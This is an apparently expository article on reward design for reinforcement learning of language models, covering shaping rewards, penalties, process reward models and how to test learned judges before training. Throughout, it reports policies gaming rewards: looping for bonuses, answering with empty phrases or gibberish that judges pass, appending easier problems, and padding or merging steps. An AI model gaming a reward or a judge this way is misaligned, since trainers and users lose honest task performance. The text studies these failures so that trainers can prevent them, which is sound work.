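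Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reduced the bicycle problem to a 20-by-20 grid, with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. The agent earned 1 for every move right or down, the two directions that lead to the goal. It got worse with practice because it learned to collect the bonus without ever reaching the goal. With their discount factor of 0.99, an agent that alternates between right and left earns 1 on every second step, for a discounted total of about 50. The bonuses on a direct walk to the goal total a little over 30. The direct walk would earn more only if reaching the goal carried a separate reward of at least roughly 25.

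A loop like this does less damage when the task is meant to continue. Harutyunyan and colleagues also trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart for as long as possible, with a bonus for pushing the cart towards the side on which the pole was leaning. Repeatedly collecting the bonus was harmless because it kept the pole up. But the bonus slightly changed which behaviour was optimal, since an agent that held the pole still and perfectly upright would earn no bonus.

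*Shaping*, a set of lecture slides by Parr (2024), describes a robot footballer whose designers added a reward for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it over and over, and never tries to score. Parr also gives a test that a designer can do on paper. Without discounting, the step rewards along any sequence of moves that returns the agent to where it started must add up to zero. If the total is positive, the agent can collect more reward by repeating the sequence.

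The best-known case is an agent trained on the score of the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit each one as it reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more than human players on average. DeepMind (2020) presents this as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, which doesn't quite match OpenAI's account, because the game did not directly reward progress round the course. Rewriting the target rewards as a potential would have removed the circling but left the agent with little reason to race, so the designers needed a reward for finishing.

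In each case the agent found an event that earned a reward, could happen again, and took little effort to set up again. Repeated bonuses therefore favour long episodes. If finishing earns 1 and every step earns a bonus b, an agent that could finish after T steps of an episode lasting up to H steps does better by never finishing whenever b(H − T) is greater than 1. With a bonus of 0.02, fifty extra steps earn as much as reaching the goal.

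Repeated penalties have the opposite effect. If success earns a reward of 1, each step carries a penalty of c, and an attempt takes T steps and succeeds with probability p, then giving up at once is better whenever cT is greater than p. With a penalty of 0.02 and attempts of twenty steps, an agent that succeeds less than 40% of the time gains by quitting. If it can't quit, it gains by avoiding whatever triggers the penalty, which may be every useful action.

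Giving each bonus only once per episode prevents the loops. If a bonus is only a hint, the potential form prevents them too and may save some tuning. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run, with extra rewards for posture, height and symmetric joints, given either directly or as differences of potentials. The potential form barely sped up learning, but it was much less sensitive to the size of each term. They dropped the discount from the shaping formula while keeping it in training, because training was unstable otherwise, so their version doesn't strictly have the guarantee.

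### Reward functions written by language models

Some trainers now have a language model write the reward code, which can contain the same mistake. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote reward functions for nine grid-world puzzles, and conventional reinforcement learning agents trained on them. For a puzzle in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, one function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time. With the study's discount of 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 on every step is worth up to 2 in total, which is more than a goal reward of 1 many steps away.

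On average, the generated rewards raised success on that puzzle from 2.3% to 58.3% across ten runs. But the standard deviation was 47 points, so a typical run either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. On a puzzle about crossing a gap in a lava field, success fell from 64.4% with no shaping to 38.2%. In another, where the agent had to navigate four rooms, the plain task reward beat everything else, including the rewards that people had written. Besides giving the agent too many small bonuses, the language model sometimes made mistakes about the environment, such as mixing up the numbers that stood for different actions. That problem disappeared from the final code once the prompt fully documented the interface.

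The study's remedy was to train an agent briefly, look for warning signs such as high reward with low success, and ask the model to revise its code. Success rose to 97.6% on the key-and-door puzzle and from 31.2% to 86.7% on a harder corridor puzzle. The warnings explain only part of the improvement, because the revision prompt also contained a fixed list of common mistakes. With that list but no specific warnings, corridor success was still 70.7%, compared with 11.5% when the model saw only the numbers. In a small rerun, turning off the warning for high reward and low success raised corridor success from 71% to 100%, apparently because that warning had been forcing needless revisions. In a stricter comparison, the original prompt included the same documentation and advice as the revision prompt, and none of the six differences across three language models and two puzzles was statistically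 reliable after correction for multiple tests. Advice about flooding may help most before the model writes any code.

### How large a penalty should be

If the rule check never makes a mistake, the penalty only has to exceed what the agent gains by breaking the rule. In the opening example, skipping the lookup saved one step worth 0.02, so any penalty above 0.02 makes following the rule the better choice. If skipping also raised the chance of success from 60% to 80%, with success worth 1, the agent would gain another 0.2, and the penalty would have to exceed 0.22.

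There is no matching upper limit on what makes compliance optimal. A policy that succeeds without breaking the rule never pays the penalty, so it beats doing nothing however large the penalty is. The difficulty lies in getting there from a policy that breaks rules constantly and seldom succeeds. Suppose success is worth 1, the present policy succeeds 5% of the time, and each attempt includes two violations at 0.2 apiece. The expected score for trying is

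0.05 × 1 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.35,

while doing nothing scores 0. An agent that compares the things it currently knows how to do will learn to do nothing. Li and Shi call this the *inaction trap*.

More generally, if a policy succeeds with probability p and commits k violations per attempt, trying beats doing nothing only while the penalty is below p/k, which is 0.025 here. If breaking the rule gains the agent 0.02, the penalty has to fall between 0.02 and 0.025. If it gains 0.2, no penalty is both large enough to deter the violation and small enough to keep the starting policy trying. The trainer then has to raise p or lower k first, for instance by training on easier tasks or on demonstrations of compliant behaviour, and gradually raise the penalty afterwards. A few dozen rollouts from the starting policy are enough for a rough estimate of p and k.

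Group-relative training makes the problem worse, because a smaller penalty may not help. Suppose three of four rollouts try, fail and commit two violations each, while the fourth does nothing. With a penalty of 0.2 per violation, their scores are −0.4, −0.4, −0.4 and 0. The inactive rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as one success and three failures would get. Cutting the penalty to 0.002 doesn't change these advantages. At a 5% success rate, two-thirds of groups of eight likewise contain no successes.

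A small reward for the compliant action helps only partly. If one of the three failures is replaced with an attempt that does the lookup, earns 0.1 for it, breaks no rule and still fails, the advantages become +1.21 for the compliant attempt, +0.77 for the inactive one and −0.99 for the two violators. Training now reinforces the compliant attempt most, but it still makes doing nothing more likely. Attaching the penalty to the offending action alone, instead of adding it to the rollout's total, avoids reinforcing every action in the inactive rollout. Even then, making one action less likely makes the alternatives more likely, and these may include ending the conversation.

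### Penalties from a rule check

Li and Shi's experiments from July 2026 are the most direct test of such penalties. Before each action takes effect, a fixed program checks the state and the proposed action. It attaches a penalty to the action's tokens if the action breaks a rule, and a credit if the action meets an outstanding requirement, such as reading a file before overwriting it. The method normalises these scores separately from the outcome reward so that neither dominates the other. Training starts with a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour, and the step scores fade out once the agent reliably complies.

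Li and Shi argue that penalties supply the variance a group needs more dependably than credit for progress does, because usually some attempts contain a particular bad action and others don't. Late in training, when every attempt succeeds, a penalty can still separate the successes that followed the rules from those that didn't. But penalties are not quite as dependable as Li and Shi suggest, because a penalty for skipping the lookup gives no training signal while every rollout skips it. The scripted demonstrations are meant to provide some compliant behaviour to reinforce.

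In simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters trained with the full method committed almost no violations and still had high success rates. They took about as many actions as before, so they had not avoided penalties by doing less.

Li and Shi then used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent types real commands into a computer. The check flagged destructive commands, such as those that delete directories or drop a database.

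| Five training runs, model with 4 billion parameters | Outcome reward only | With harm penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per rollout | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
| Share of tasks solved | 0.122 ± 0.076 | 0.097 ± 0.060 |
| Productive actions per rollout | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell from nearly one per productive action to about one per twenty. The success rates are too low and too variable to show whether the penalty reduced success. An agent that solves a tenth of its tasks also loses little by avoiding dangerous commands, since most of them weren't helping it. A more capable agent, for which destructive shortcuts often work, would be a much harder test, and Li and Shi acknowledge that they haven't run it.

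Li and Shi draw four design rules from these and other experiments. First, a penalty should target a specific action that a program can recognise, never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps. In the account lookup example, this means penalising the unverified change rather than the missing lookup, since an agent that is still reading the customer's message hasn't done a lookup either. Second, the outcome reward should remain the reason to act. Third, each penalty should come with a credit for the compliant alternative. Fourth, the compliant behaviour must be something the policy already does sometimes, and its target must be hard to fake. When Li and Shi removed both the credits and the demonstrations, agents no longer became both successful and compliant in every run.

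The clearest evidence that an outcome reward is needed comes from an experiment that trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean. The agent builds a proof from commands called *tactics*, and Lean rejects any that don't work. When the only training signal was a penalty for rejected tactics, success fell to practically zero in all three runs, since an agent that attempts nothing makes no errors. When a credit for progress was added, two runs collapsed and one reached full success. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a credit helps but the agent still gains by doing nothing. Three signals without penalties avoided collapse in every run, even one that rewarded any valid tactic whether or not it advanced the proof. Rejected tactics are also a poor thing to penalise because, unlike deleting a database in system administration, they are a normal part of the work.

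Three to five runs per setting is a small number for a method that fails either completely or not at all. The chart of the customer-service and system-administration results is also inconsistent, with three runs in its heading and five in its caption. All the models are small by the standards of late 2026. Li and Shi ask readers to focus on the pattern of collapse and survival in the theorem-proving comparison and ignore the exact figures.

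### Rules that fit the task badly

An outcome reward does not always prevent the trap. Li and Shi also trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a simulated airline help desk, where success depends on judging what the customer wants and what the airline's policy allows. They first added general rules like those that had worked on file operations, such as confirming before making a risky call. Within a few iterations, the agent stopped making risky calls. At the start of training it earned the outcome reward only about 9% of the time, so avoiding the penalties mattered more.

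Rules drawn from the airline's policy did better. Some concerned procedure, such as fetching the customer's identity and reservation before changing a booking. Others ruled out changes that were bound to fail, such as modifying a basic-economy ticket. Neither kind caused a collapse, but on average neither beat training on outcomes alone. Over 20 iterations, the average reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with outcomes alone, and from 0.10 to 0.35 with the rules about impossible changes. An agent can learn from such rules which changes are allowed but not which one the customer is asking for, and a rule that captured the request would amount to a full description of the task.

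Li and Shi explain the contrast by saying that the tailored rules served the outcome and the general ones didn't. That can't be the whole explanation, because their penalties in the earlier customer-service tasks enforced a rule that doesn't serve the outcome. Differences in the set-up may matter as much. Li and Shi mention fading out the step scores early only for the tailored rules, and fading would shorten the period in which a weak agent has more to lose than to gain by acting.

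Generic rules can work when the task is mostly following a workflow. Li and Shi replaced all their hand-written rules for chains of file operations with three generic ones, based only on whether each tool observes, changes, verifies or ends something and on the error codes it returns. Training was almost as efficient as with the original rules. On the same tasks, adding the step scores to the rollout's total instead of attaching them to the responsible actions doubled the number of rollouts the agent needed. Leaving the scores at full strength after the agent had learned to comply produced long rollouts full of unnecessary compliance, as one would expect from a repeated bonus.

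All these penalties came from programs that apply their rules exactly. When Li and Shi replaced the program with a learned critic, training failed.

### Credit for progress

The same program can reward progress. Lean lists the goals that remain in an unfinished proof, so they are easy to count. Li and Shi gave a bonus each time the count fell and compared this with training on the outcome alone, using algebra problems from a standard benchmark. With a 4-billion-parameter model, agents reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 iterations with the bonus and 7.0 without it. Both versions ended at about 100%, so the bonus sped up training but did not improve the final policy.

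With 30 billion parameters, runs with the credit averaged 5.4 iterations and outcome-only runs averaged 8.5, but the outcome-only average excludes three of five runs that became unstable and had to stop. With a more conservative optimiser (the procedure that turns rewards into changes in the model's weights), all five outcome-only runs stayed stable and averaged 19.2 iterations. Li and Shi compare this with the 5.4 iterations to describe the credit as about 3.6 times faster. But they did not run the credit with the conservative optimiser, so the figure combines the effects of the credit and the optimiser. They acknowledge that such results can be fragile. An early single run showed a 2.4-fold speed-up, but when they repeated it with identical settings, the credit was slower.

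Li and Shi call this credit a "potential", but it does not meet the potential-based condition. It adds reward when the number of goals falls and subtracts nothing when the number rises. Tactics often split one goal into several, so the total credit depends on the sequence of tactics. The table compares three attempts that start with one goal, where each credit is worth β. The last column uses a true potential of −β per remaining goal, with no discount and a potential of zero at the end of every attempt.

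| Attempt | Goals remaining | Li and Shi's credit | True potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proves the goal directly | 1 → 0 | β | β |
| Splits it in two and proves both | 1 → 2 → 1 → 0 | 2β | β |
| Splits it in two, proves one and gives up | 1 → 2 → 1 | β | β |

The roundabout proof earns more credit than the direct one, which earns only as much as the failed attempt. An agent could exploit this by introducing trivial side goals and proving them one after another, much like the cyclist riding in circles. This did not spoil the results, perhaps because the problems were easy enough for both methods to master within 30 iterations. On harder theorems, where adding trivial goals is easier than finding a proof, an agent would have more time and more incentive to discover the exploit.

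Subtracting β whenever the number of goals rises is a better compromise than switching to the true potential, which would give every attempt the same total and so remove the signal that made the credit useful when all attempts fail. With this penalty, the direct and roundabout proofs both get β, the abandoned attempt gets nothing, and among failures from the same starting point, those that leave fewer goals unproved still score higher.

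## Choosing a learned scorer and combining its step scores

Lean can check each step of a proof because the proof is written in a formal language. Most work that trainers want to reward has no such checker. For example, no fixed program can decide whether a line of algebra explained in plain English follows from the one before. The trainer needs a learned judge, and has to decide what to train it on, what its scores should mean and how to combine the scores of many steps into a reward. Policies have exploited a bad method of combining scores even when the judge was fairly accurate.

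### Where the step labels come from

The most direct method is to have people mark each step as right or wrong and train a model to predict their marks. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, took a mathematical language model with 7 billion parameters, replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score, and trained the model to classify steps using the human labels in PRM800K. Such labels are expensive to collect, and PRM800K's roughly 800,000 labels cover only 12,000 problems, as Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScalePRM*. *StepWiser* (2025) calls this kind of annotation generally infeasible for larger and more varied datasets.

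Many trainers therefore estimate the labels by sampling continuations. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how a language model receives the problem and the solution up to a certain step, then finishes the solution several times independently. The step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right final answer. This requires a known answer and a lot of computation. OmegaPRM reduces the computation by using binary search to find only the first error. It tests the middle step, then the middle of whichever half must contain the error, so a 16-step solution takes about four tests instead of sixteen.

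Implicit step rewards need only outcome labels. The trainer keeps one copy of a language model fixed as a reference and trains another copy on whole solutions labelled right or wrong. The reward for a solution is a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two copies give it. A solution's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per step:

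rᵢ = β log [π(stepᵢ | earlier steps) / π_ref(stepᵢ | earlier steps)].

If the trained copy gives a step twice the probability that the reference does, the step earns about 0.69β. Liu and colleagues describe PRIME, a method that keeps retraining such a model on the policy's latest rollouts. However, the outcome labels constrain only the total reward, so the model may divide it incorrectly among the steps.

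A prompted language model can judge steps without any training, and its verdicts can be used to train a smaller judge. Rahman and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times, took a majority vote on every step, and trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on the written checks that matched the vote. On 788 steps that they labelled themselves, the majority vote matched their labels 89% of the time and a single check 76%. Showing the checker the reference answer produced a slightly worse judge. The checker tended to pass flawed steps when the final answer was right and to fail sound steps when it was wrong.

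A probe takes the least compute to run of any judge. The trainer collects labelled examples, records a model's activations on each one as a list of numbers h, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for steps of one kind and low for the rest. A standard function then converts the result to a probability. This probability concerns only the labelled property, such as whether a statement is false. If the activations come from the policy itself, training can change them, which matters when the trainer uses probes for penalties.

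### Three things a step score can mean

Suppose a shop charges £3 per pen and £6 for delivery, and an order costs £27. A model has to work out how many pens the customer bought, and it solves such problems half the time. The chances of success below are invented for illustration.

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The order costs £27." | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
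| "The pens cost 27 − 6 = £21." | Yes | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| "21 ÷ 3 = 8, so there are 8 pens." | No | 0.3 | −0.6 |

The chance of success stays above zero after the mistake because the model sometimes checks its arithmetic and corrects it. The first step is correct but makes no progress. Even an exact checker does not show whether a correct step makes progress. Kim and Yun note that Lean can accept a tactic as sound although it does nothing to finish the proof.

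Sampled continuations measure the chance of success, but trainers often use them to label steps as correct or incorrect. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight continuations per step and labelled a step correct if at least one reached the right answer. With a 0.3 chance of recovery, the wrong division above would be labelled correct 94% of the time. On a problem so hard that even a sound step leads to the right answer only 5% of the time, all eight continuations would fail 66% of the time, and the step would be labelled incorrect. Requiring more successes would make this second error more common, and Zhang and colleagues found that stricter thresholds produced worse judges.

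One study compared judges trained on labels from different sources, using ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which human experts marked the first error. Each judge's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of flawed solutions in which it finds the first error and the percentage of error-free solutions that it passes. The judge trained on human labels had an average F1 of 56.5, compared with 46.5 for labels from a prompted language model and 40.1 for labels from sampled continuations, even though the human set was less than a third the size of the others. Continuations did best on easy school problems. On the hardest problems, the judge trained on them passed only 54% of error-free solutions, compared with 86% for the judge trained on human labels. The comparison somewhat favours human labels, because people also marked the test, and because the test measures whether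 steps are correct, whereas continuation labels estimate the chance of success.

The confusion also makes judges miss flawed reasoning that leads to a right answer. On solutions that contained an error but ended correctly, a judge trained on a public set of continuation labels found the error in 3.8% of cases on average, while a judge trained from the same base model on human labels found it in 38.2%. Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping only solutions where the sampled continuations and a prompted judge agreed on the location of the first error, which discarded about 60% of the data. Their final 7-billion-parameter judge, trained on the filtered data, reached an F1 of 73.5.

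A trainer can make the opposite mistake by using the chance of success as the reward for each step. After the second step in the pen example, the model could repeatedly restate that the pens cost £21 and receive 0.9 each time. A reward for progress gives these repetitions nothing, but progress is a difference of potentials, so it has the limits described earlier for group-relative training. A correctness score is the right choice when a step matters in itself, as the account lookup does.

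### Sum, average, minimum or last step

Suppose a judge scores each step from 0 to 1, and a three-step solution receives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. The policy could write the same solution in nine steps, either by splitting each step into three parts that each get that step's score, or by inserting six trivial remarks that each score 1. It could also put everything into one step, which the judge scores 0.8. The mathematics is equally good in every version.

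| Version | Sum | Average | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Nine steps, by splitting | 7.2 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Nine steps, with six trivial remarks before the last step | 8.4 | 0.93 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| One merged step | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The sum rewards both splitting steps and padding with easy ones. Splitting doesn't change the average, but padding with easy steps raises it. If the rollouts in a group are otherwise alike, group-relative training will turn the small difference between 0.80 and 0.93 into a large advantage.

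Using the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution rewards merging steps, because a weak step can go unnoticed inside a larger one. Random errors by the judge strengthen this incentive. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of good steps, it will reject at least one step in 14% of sound three-step solutions and 37% of sound nine-step ones. Multiplying the step scores, another common rule, penalises extra steps even without such errors, because every score below 1 lowers the product.

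Using only the last step's score doesn't reward padding or merging steps here, but it ignores the scores of all earlier steps. It suits a judge trained on sampled continuations, whose last score already estimates whether the whole solution succeeds. When Zhang and colleagues used judges to pick the best of eight solutions, the last score worked best for judges trained on continuations, while the product or minimum of the step scores worked best for judges trained on human or language-model labels. They did not test whether this holds when a policy is trained against the scores.

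### Why summed scores collapsed

Cheng and colleagues did train against them. Using their judge trained on PRM800K, they gave each step the sum of the scores from that step onwards, as reinforcement learning normally does. The run collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

One of their training examples shows the cause. The solution began with three planning steps, which the judge scored highly, followed by six calculation steps that included errors. Training on summed scores made the planning more likely and the faulty calculation less likely. The policy therefore learned to plan and never calculate.

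Their remedy, called PURE, bases credit on the worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the minimum score, and later steps receive zero. In practice they approximate this by reweighting the scores,

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

and then adding them up as usual. A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With their setting of T = 0.1, the three-step solution in the table totals 0.63 and the padded one 0.66, so padding still gains a little.

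With this change, training on the judge's scores alone stayed stable for over 200 training steps. The best saved version averaged 49.3%, against 48.3% for training on correct answers. But at about training step 270, the judge's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The judge scores each step of an answer based only on the text up to that point, so it gave a harmless opening a high score even when the opening was the entire answer. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the judge alone.

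Adding an outcome reward for 800 of the 8,000 training problems prevented that collapse and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of the 5-point advantage over outcome-only training came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score was 82.5% with the combined rewards and 60.0% with outcome rewards alone. On the other four benchmarks, the averages were 46.0% and 45.3%, respectively. The gains on the other two base models, 3.8 and 2.7 points, are more convincing because they are spread over several benchmarks. All these figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which overstates how well methods that later collapse perform.

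In one run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, and training collapsed despite the outcome reward. Long, repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check at step 361, and the collapse came within five updates. Treating the repetitive solutions as wrong did not help much, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

### Splitting, merging and repeating

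Rahman and colleagues tried several ways of using one judge to reward a policy, and found that the policy exploited the judge by writing more steps or fewer, depending on the reward. The judge wrote out its reasoning about each step, marked the step correct or incorrect, and ended with a verdict on the whole solution. One reward gave 40% of its weight to the share of steps marked correct and 60% to the verdict. Under this reward, the policy learned to break simple arithmetic into many small steps, and its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps early in training to 39 later. This reward produced the lowest accuracy of the four they compared.

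Another reward divided each step's score by the number of steps, so the scores of a fully correct solution added up to 1 regardless of its length. But the method subtracted the group's average step score from each step before adding the scores up. Suppose a group contains two correct solutions, one with nine steps that earn 1/9 each and one with a single step that earns 1. The ten step scores average 0.2, so the one-step solution gets 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 and the nine-step solution gets 9 × (1/9 − 0.2) = −0.8. The policy learned to put its whole solution into a single step. Cheng and colleagues had the same problem when they subtracted an average step score as a baseline. Adding up each solution's scores before comparing solutions removes this particular bias.

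Step marks worked best when used to decide which steps the verdict should apply to. This method reinforced only the steps marked correct in rollouts with a positive advantage, and discouraged only the steps marked incorrect in rollouts with a negative one. Accuracy averaged 44.0% across three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. The method also needed a penalty on the number of steps, because without one, solutions grew so long that the judge missed most of their errors.

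At first, the policy learned to exploit the verdict by attempting the assigned problem and then appending a different one that it could solve. The judge gave full marks for the appended solution, and test accuracy fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one answer, with nothing after it.

Rewarding good points instead of steps creates similar incentives. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compare two answers and write a critique explaining its choice. A model can pick the better answer half the time by guessing, so they added a reward for critiques that made the same points as a human critic. When this reward measured recall, the share of the human's points that appeared in the critique, the model wrote far too many criticisms, because extra ones didn't lower the reward. They switched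 to an F1 score, which also penalizes irrelevant points. Late in long training runs, the model began repeating identical criticisms. The critique reward rose while the model's choices between answers got worse, and they had to instruct the scorer to check for repetition first.

### DeepSeek's decision and later practice

The report on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Labelling steps was also hard, because automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels were too expensive to scale. They expected a learned scorer to lead to reward hacking, and retraining it would have required more computation and complicated the system. They still considered such scorers useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the added computation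 and complexity in large-scale reinforcement learning. This judgement became influential because R1 succeeded with outcome rewards.

Later work has made labels much cheaper, for example through the majority votes in *ScalePRM*. It has made less progress on defining a step, which is why policies could gain reward by splitting and merging steps. To address reward hacking, some of the newer methods that Liu and colleagues survey keep an outcome reward and limit what the step judge can add. Posterior-GRPO, which trains models to write code, rewards good reasoning only if the code passes its tests. PAPO uses step scores only to rank correct answers against one another. Its developers found that step scores alone led to reward hacking and collapse, and that multiplying them by the outcome reward gave only small, inconsistent gains. VPPO uses the judge to find the first error, then rewards the steps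 before it and penalises the rest.

Two other remedies in the survey change the scores themselves. Clip caps high step rewards so that they cannot accumulate. Delta rewards the difference between adjacent steps' scores, much as potential-based shaping does, so a long series of equally good steps earns nothing extra.

### The case for step judges

The best-established benefit of process reward models is in choosing among finished solutions. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment with 1,860 GPT-4 solutions to each problem, in which a process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems and a reward model trained on outcomes did so for 72.4%. Selection is an easier test than training, though, because the policy does not adapt to the reward model.

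Some results from training are also good. On one benchmark, Cheng and colleagues matched the accuracy of training with outcome rewards alone in about 30% as many training steps. Rahman and colleagues used their judge's final verdict as the reward and reached an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, against 43.9% for training on the known answers. Training with the judge gave higher accuracy on all six, including when they averaged 16 attempts per problem. Their result supports step-by-step checking more than step rewards, since the policy received a single score per solution. A judge that gave only a verdict, without examining the steps, did much worse.

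In the study of critiques, adding the critique reward raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. These averages are calculated from the individual benchmark scores. The paper gives the second as 64.8%, which doesn't match its own results. The model earned this reward only when it had chosen the right answer, and removing that condition reduced the average to 62.8%.

Another objection to step judges comes from a proof, cited by Liu and colleagues, that outcome labels can be as statistically efficient as step labels if the training data covers the relevant behaviour well enough. That condition is hardest to meet on tasks the policy almost never solves, where step scores were expected to help most. But a rule that rewards good steps only after a success gives no reward to a group in which every rollout fails. ARBOR, a method for training search agents, instead adds step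 scores when the outcomes are tied. This restores the learning signal, but when every rollout in a group fails, the judge is the only source of reward.

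## Testing a judge before training against it

When a judge is the only source of reward, training reinforces its mistakes along with its correct verdicts. The simplest way to look for these mistakes in advance is to compare the judge's verdicts with a fixed set of labelled answers. Editing the answers makes the test harder, and a short training run makes it harder still, because the policy then searches for answers that the judge scores wrongly.

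### Accuracy on a labelled set

People or a reliable program mark a set of answers right or wrong, and the trainer counts how often the judge agrees. A judge that scores badly is unlikely to be useful for training. But *RewardBench 2* (2025) warns that a high score on its benchmark for reward models is necessary but not sufficient for good training results. The score is a better guide to how well a judge will choose among finished answers than to how well training against it will work.

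The test covers only the kinds of answer in the set. Suppose a judge is right about 980 of 1,000 ordinary attempts at maths problems, and none of those attempts consists entirely of punctuation. Its 98% accuracy then doesn't show whether it would pass an answer made only of punctuation. If a policy happens to produce such an answer during training and is rewarded for it, it may soon produce little else.

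*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that became more accurate but worse to train against. A fixed program compared each answer with the known one, and a language model judged the answers that the program rejected. Fine-tuning this judge raised its precision on those answers (the share of its passes that were right) from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of right answers that it passed) from 0.49 to 0.62. A policy trained with the original judge averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks. With the fine-tuned judge, the best average was 55.6%, compared with 55.0% for the program alone. After about 450 iterations of training with the fine-tuned judge, the reward jumped while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy fell, because the policy had learned to get passes by submitting single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text.

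Judges with nearly equal accuracy can have very different effects on the policies trained against them. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two judges that choose the better of two responses and explain the choice. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7%, 87.9% and 88.5%, 65.2% and 65.1%). Lai and colleagues then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each judge. The reward rose both times, but one policy kept improving on other tests and the other collapsed.

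The two judges' explanations differed more than their choices. On one benchmark, the judge that led to collapse gave the wrong reason for 59.0% of its correct choices, compared with 40.0% for the other judge. For example, a judge might correctly prefer the more sympathetic response, but because it has bullet points. A policy can raise its reward from such a judge by adding bullet points. The evidence is thin, since only two judges were compared and another language model assessed their reasons, but reading a sample of explanations takes little time.

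*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found that, across twelve pairings of judge and policy, judges that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less deeply (rank correlation −0.69). None of those judges had been fine-tuned for judging, and fine-tuning may break this correlation.

### Edits that should and should not change the score

A more thorough test is to edit a solution and see how its score changes. Rewording a sound solution should make no difference, and breaking its logic should lower the score a lot. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o make eight kinds of edit to solutions from ProcessBench. They tested two 7-billion-parameter process reward models. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of success, so they used its score for the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM looks for the first error,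 so they used its lowest step score. The Qwen model is the one Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained on filtered labels.

| Edit | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording, lengthening, shortening or reordering a step | −0.01 to −0.03 | −0.02 to −0.04 |
| Changing the numbers in the question but not the solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Inserting an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
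| Swapping in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording had little effect on either judge's scores, with nearly all changes smaller than 0.1. Both judges were uneven at detecting broken logic. The Qwen judge gave some solutions with an unfounded assumption the lowest possible score and left the scores of others almost unchanged, a split that isn't visible in the averages. It is less certain which judge misses which edit, because the results for the swapped question conflict. The charts of individual results show a large change in the Skywork judge's scores and hardly any in the Qwen judge's, while the averages show the reverse. A small drop in score after the question is removed is defensible, since the reasoning may still be sound.

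In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) searched automatically for edits to correct school maths solutions that made the final answer wrong but raised the Qwen judge's score. When they averaged the step scores, they found 44 such edits, most of which padded the solution with confident but empty checks. The largest increase in score was 0.294. When they used the lowest step score instead, they found one. A trainer should therefore test a judge together with the rule that will combine its scores.

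No list of edits can rule out a serious flaw. Shihab and Afrin simulated 576 kinds of flaw with known severities and repaired them in the order their search found them. After they had repaired 96%, the worst remaining flaw was still 62% as severe as the original worst. Covering most kinds of flaw limits the average damage, but a policy can still exploit the judge if it finds a single remaining flaw.

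Trainers should also test a judge on answers with no content. Huang and colleagues built 13 kinds, including empty symbols, gibberish and bare claims to be correct, and gave them to their judges with 471 problems. Their original judge passed more than 20% of the answers of several kinds, yet no policy exploited it during training. Another judge, xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, passed about 1% or less of the answers of the main kinds, and a policy trained against it did not exploit it either. The test was informative when a judge passed few of these answers, but a high pass rate did not show which flaws a policy would exploit.

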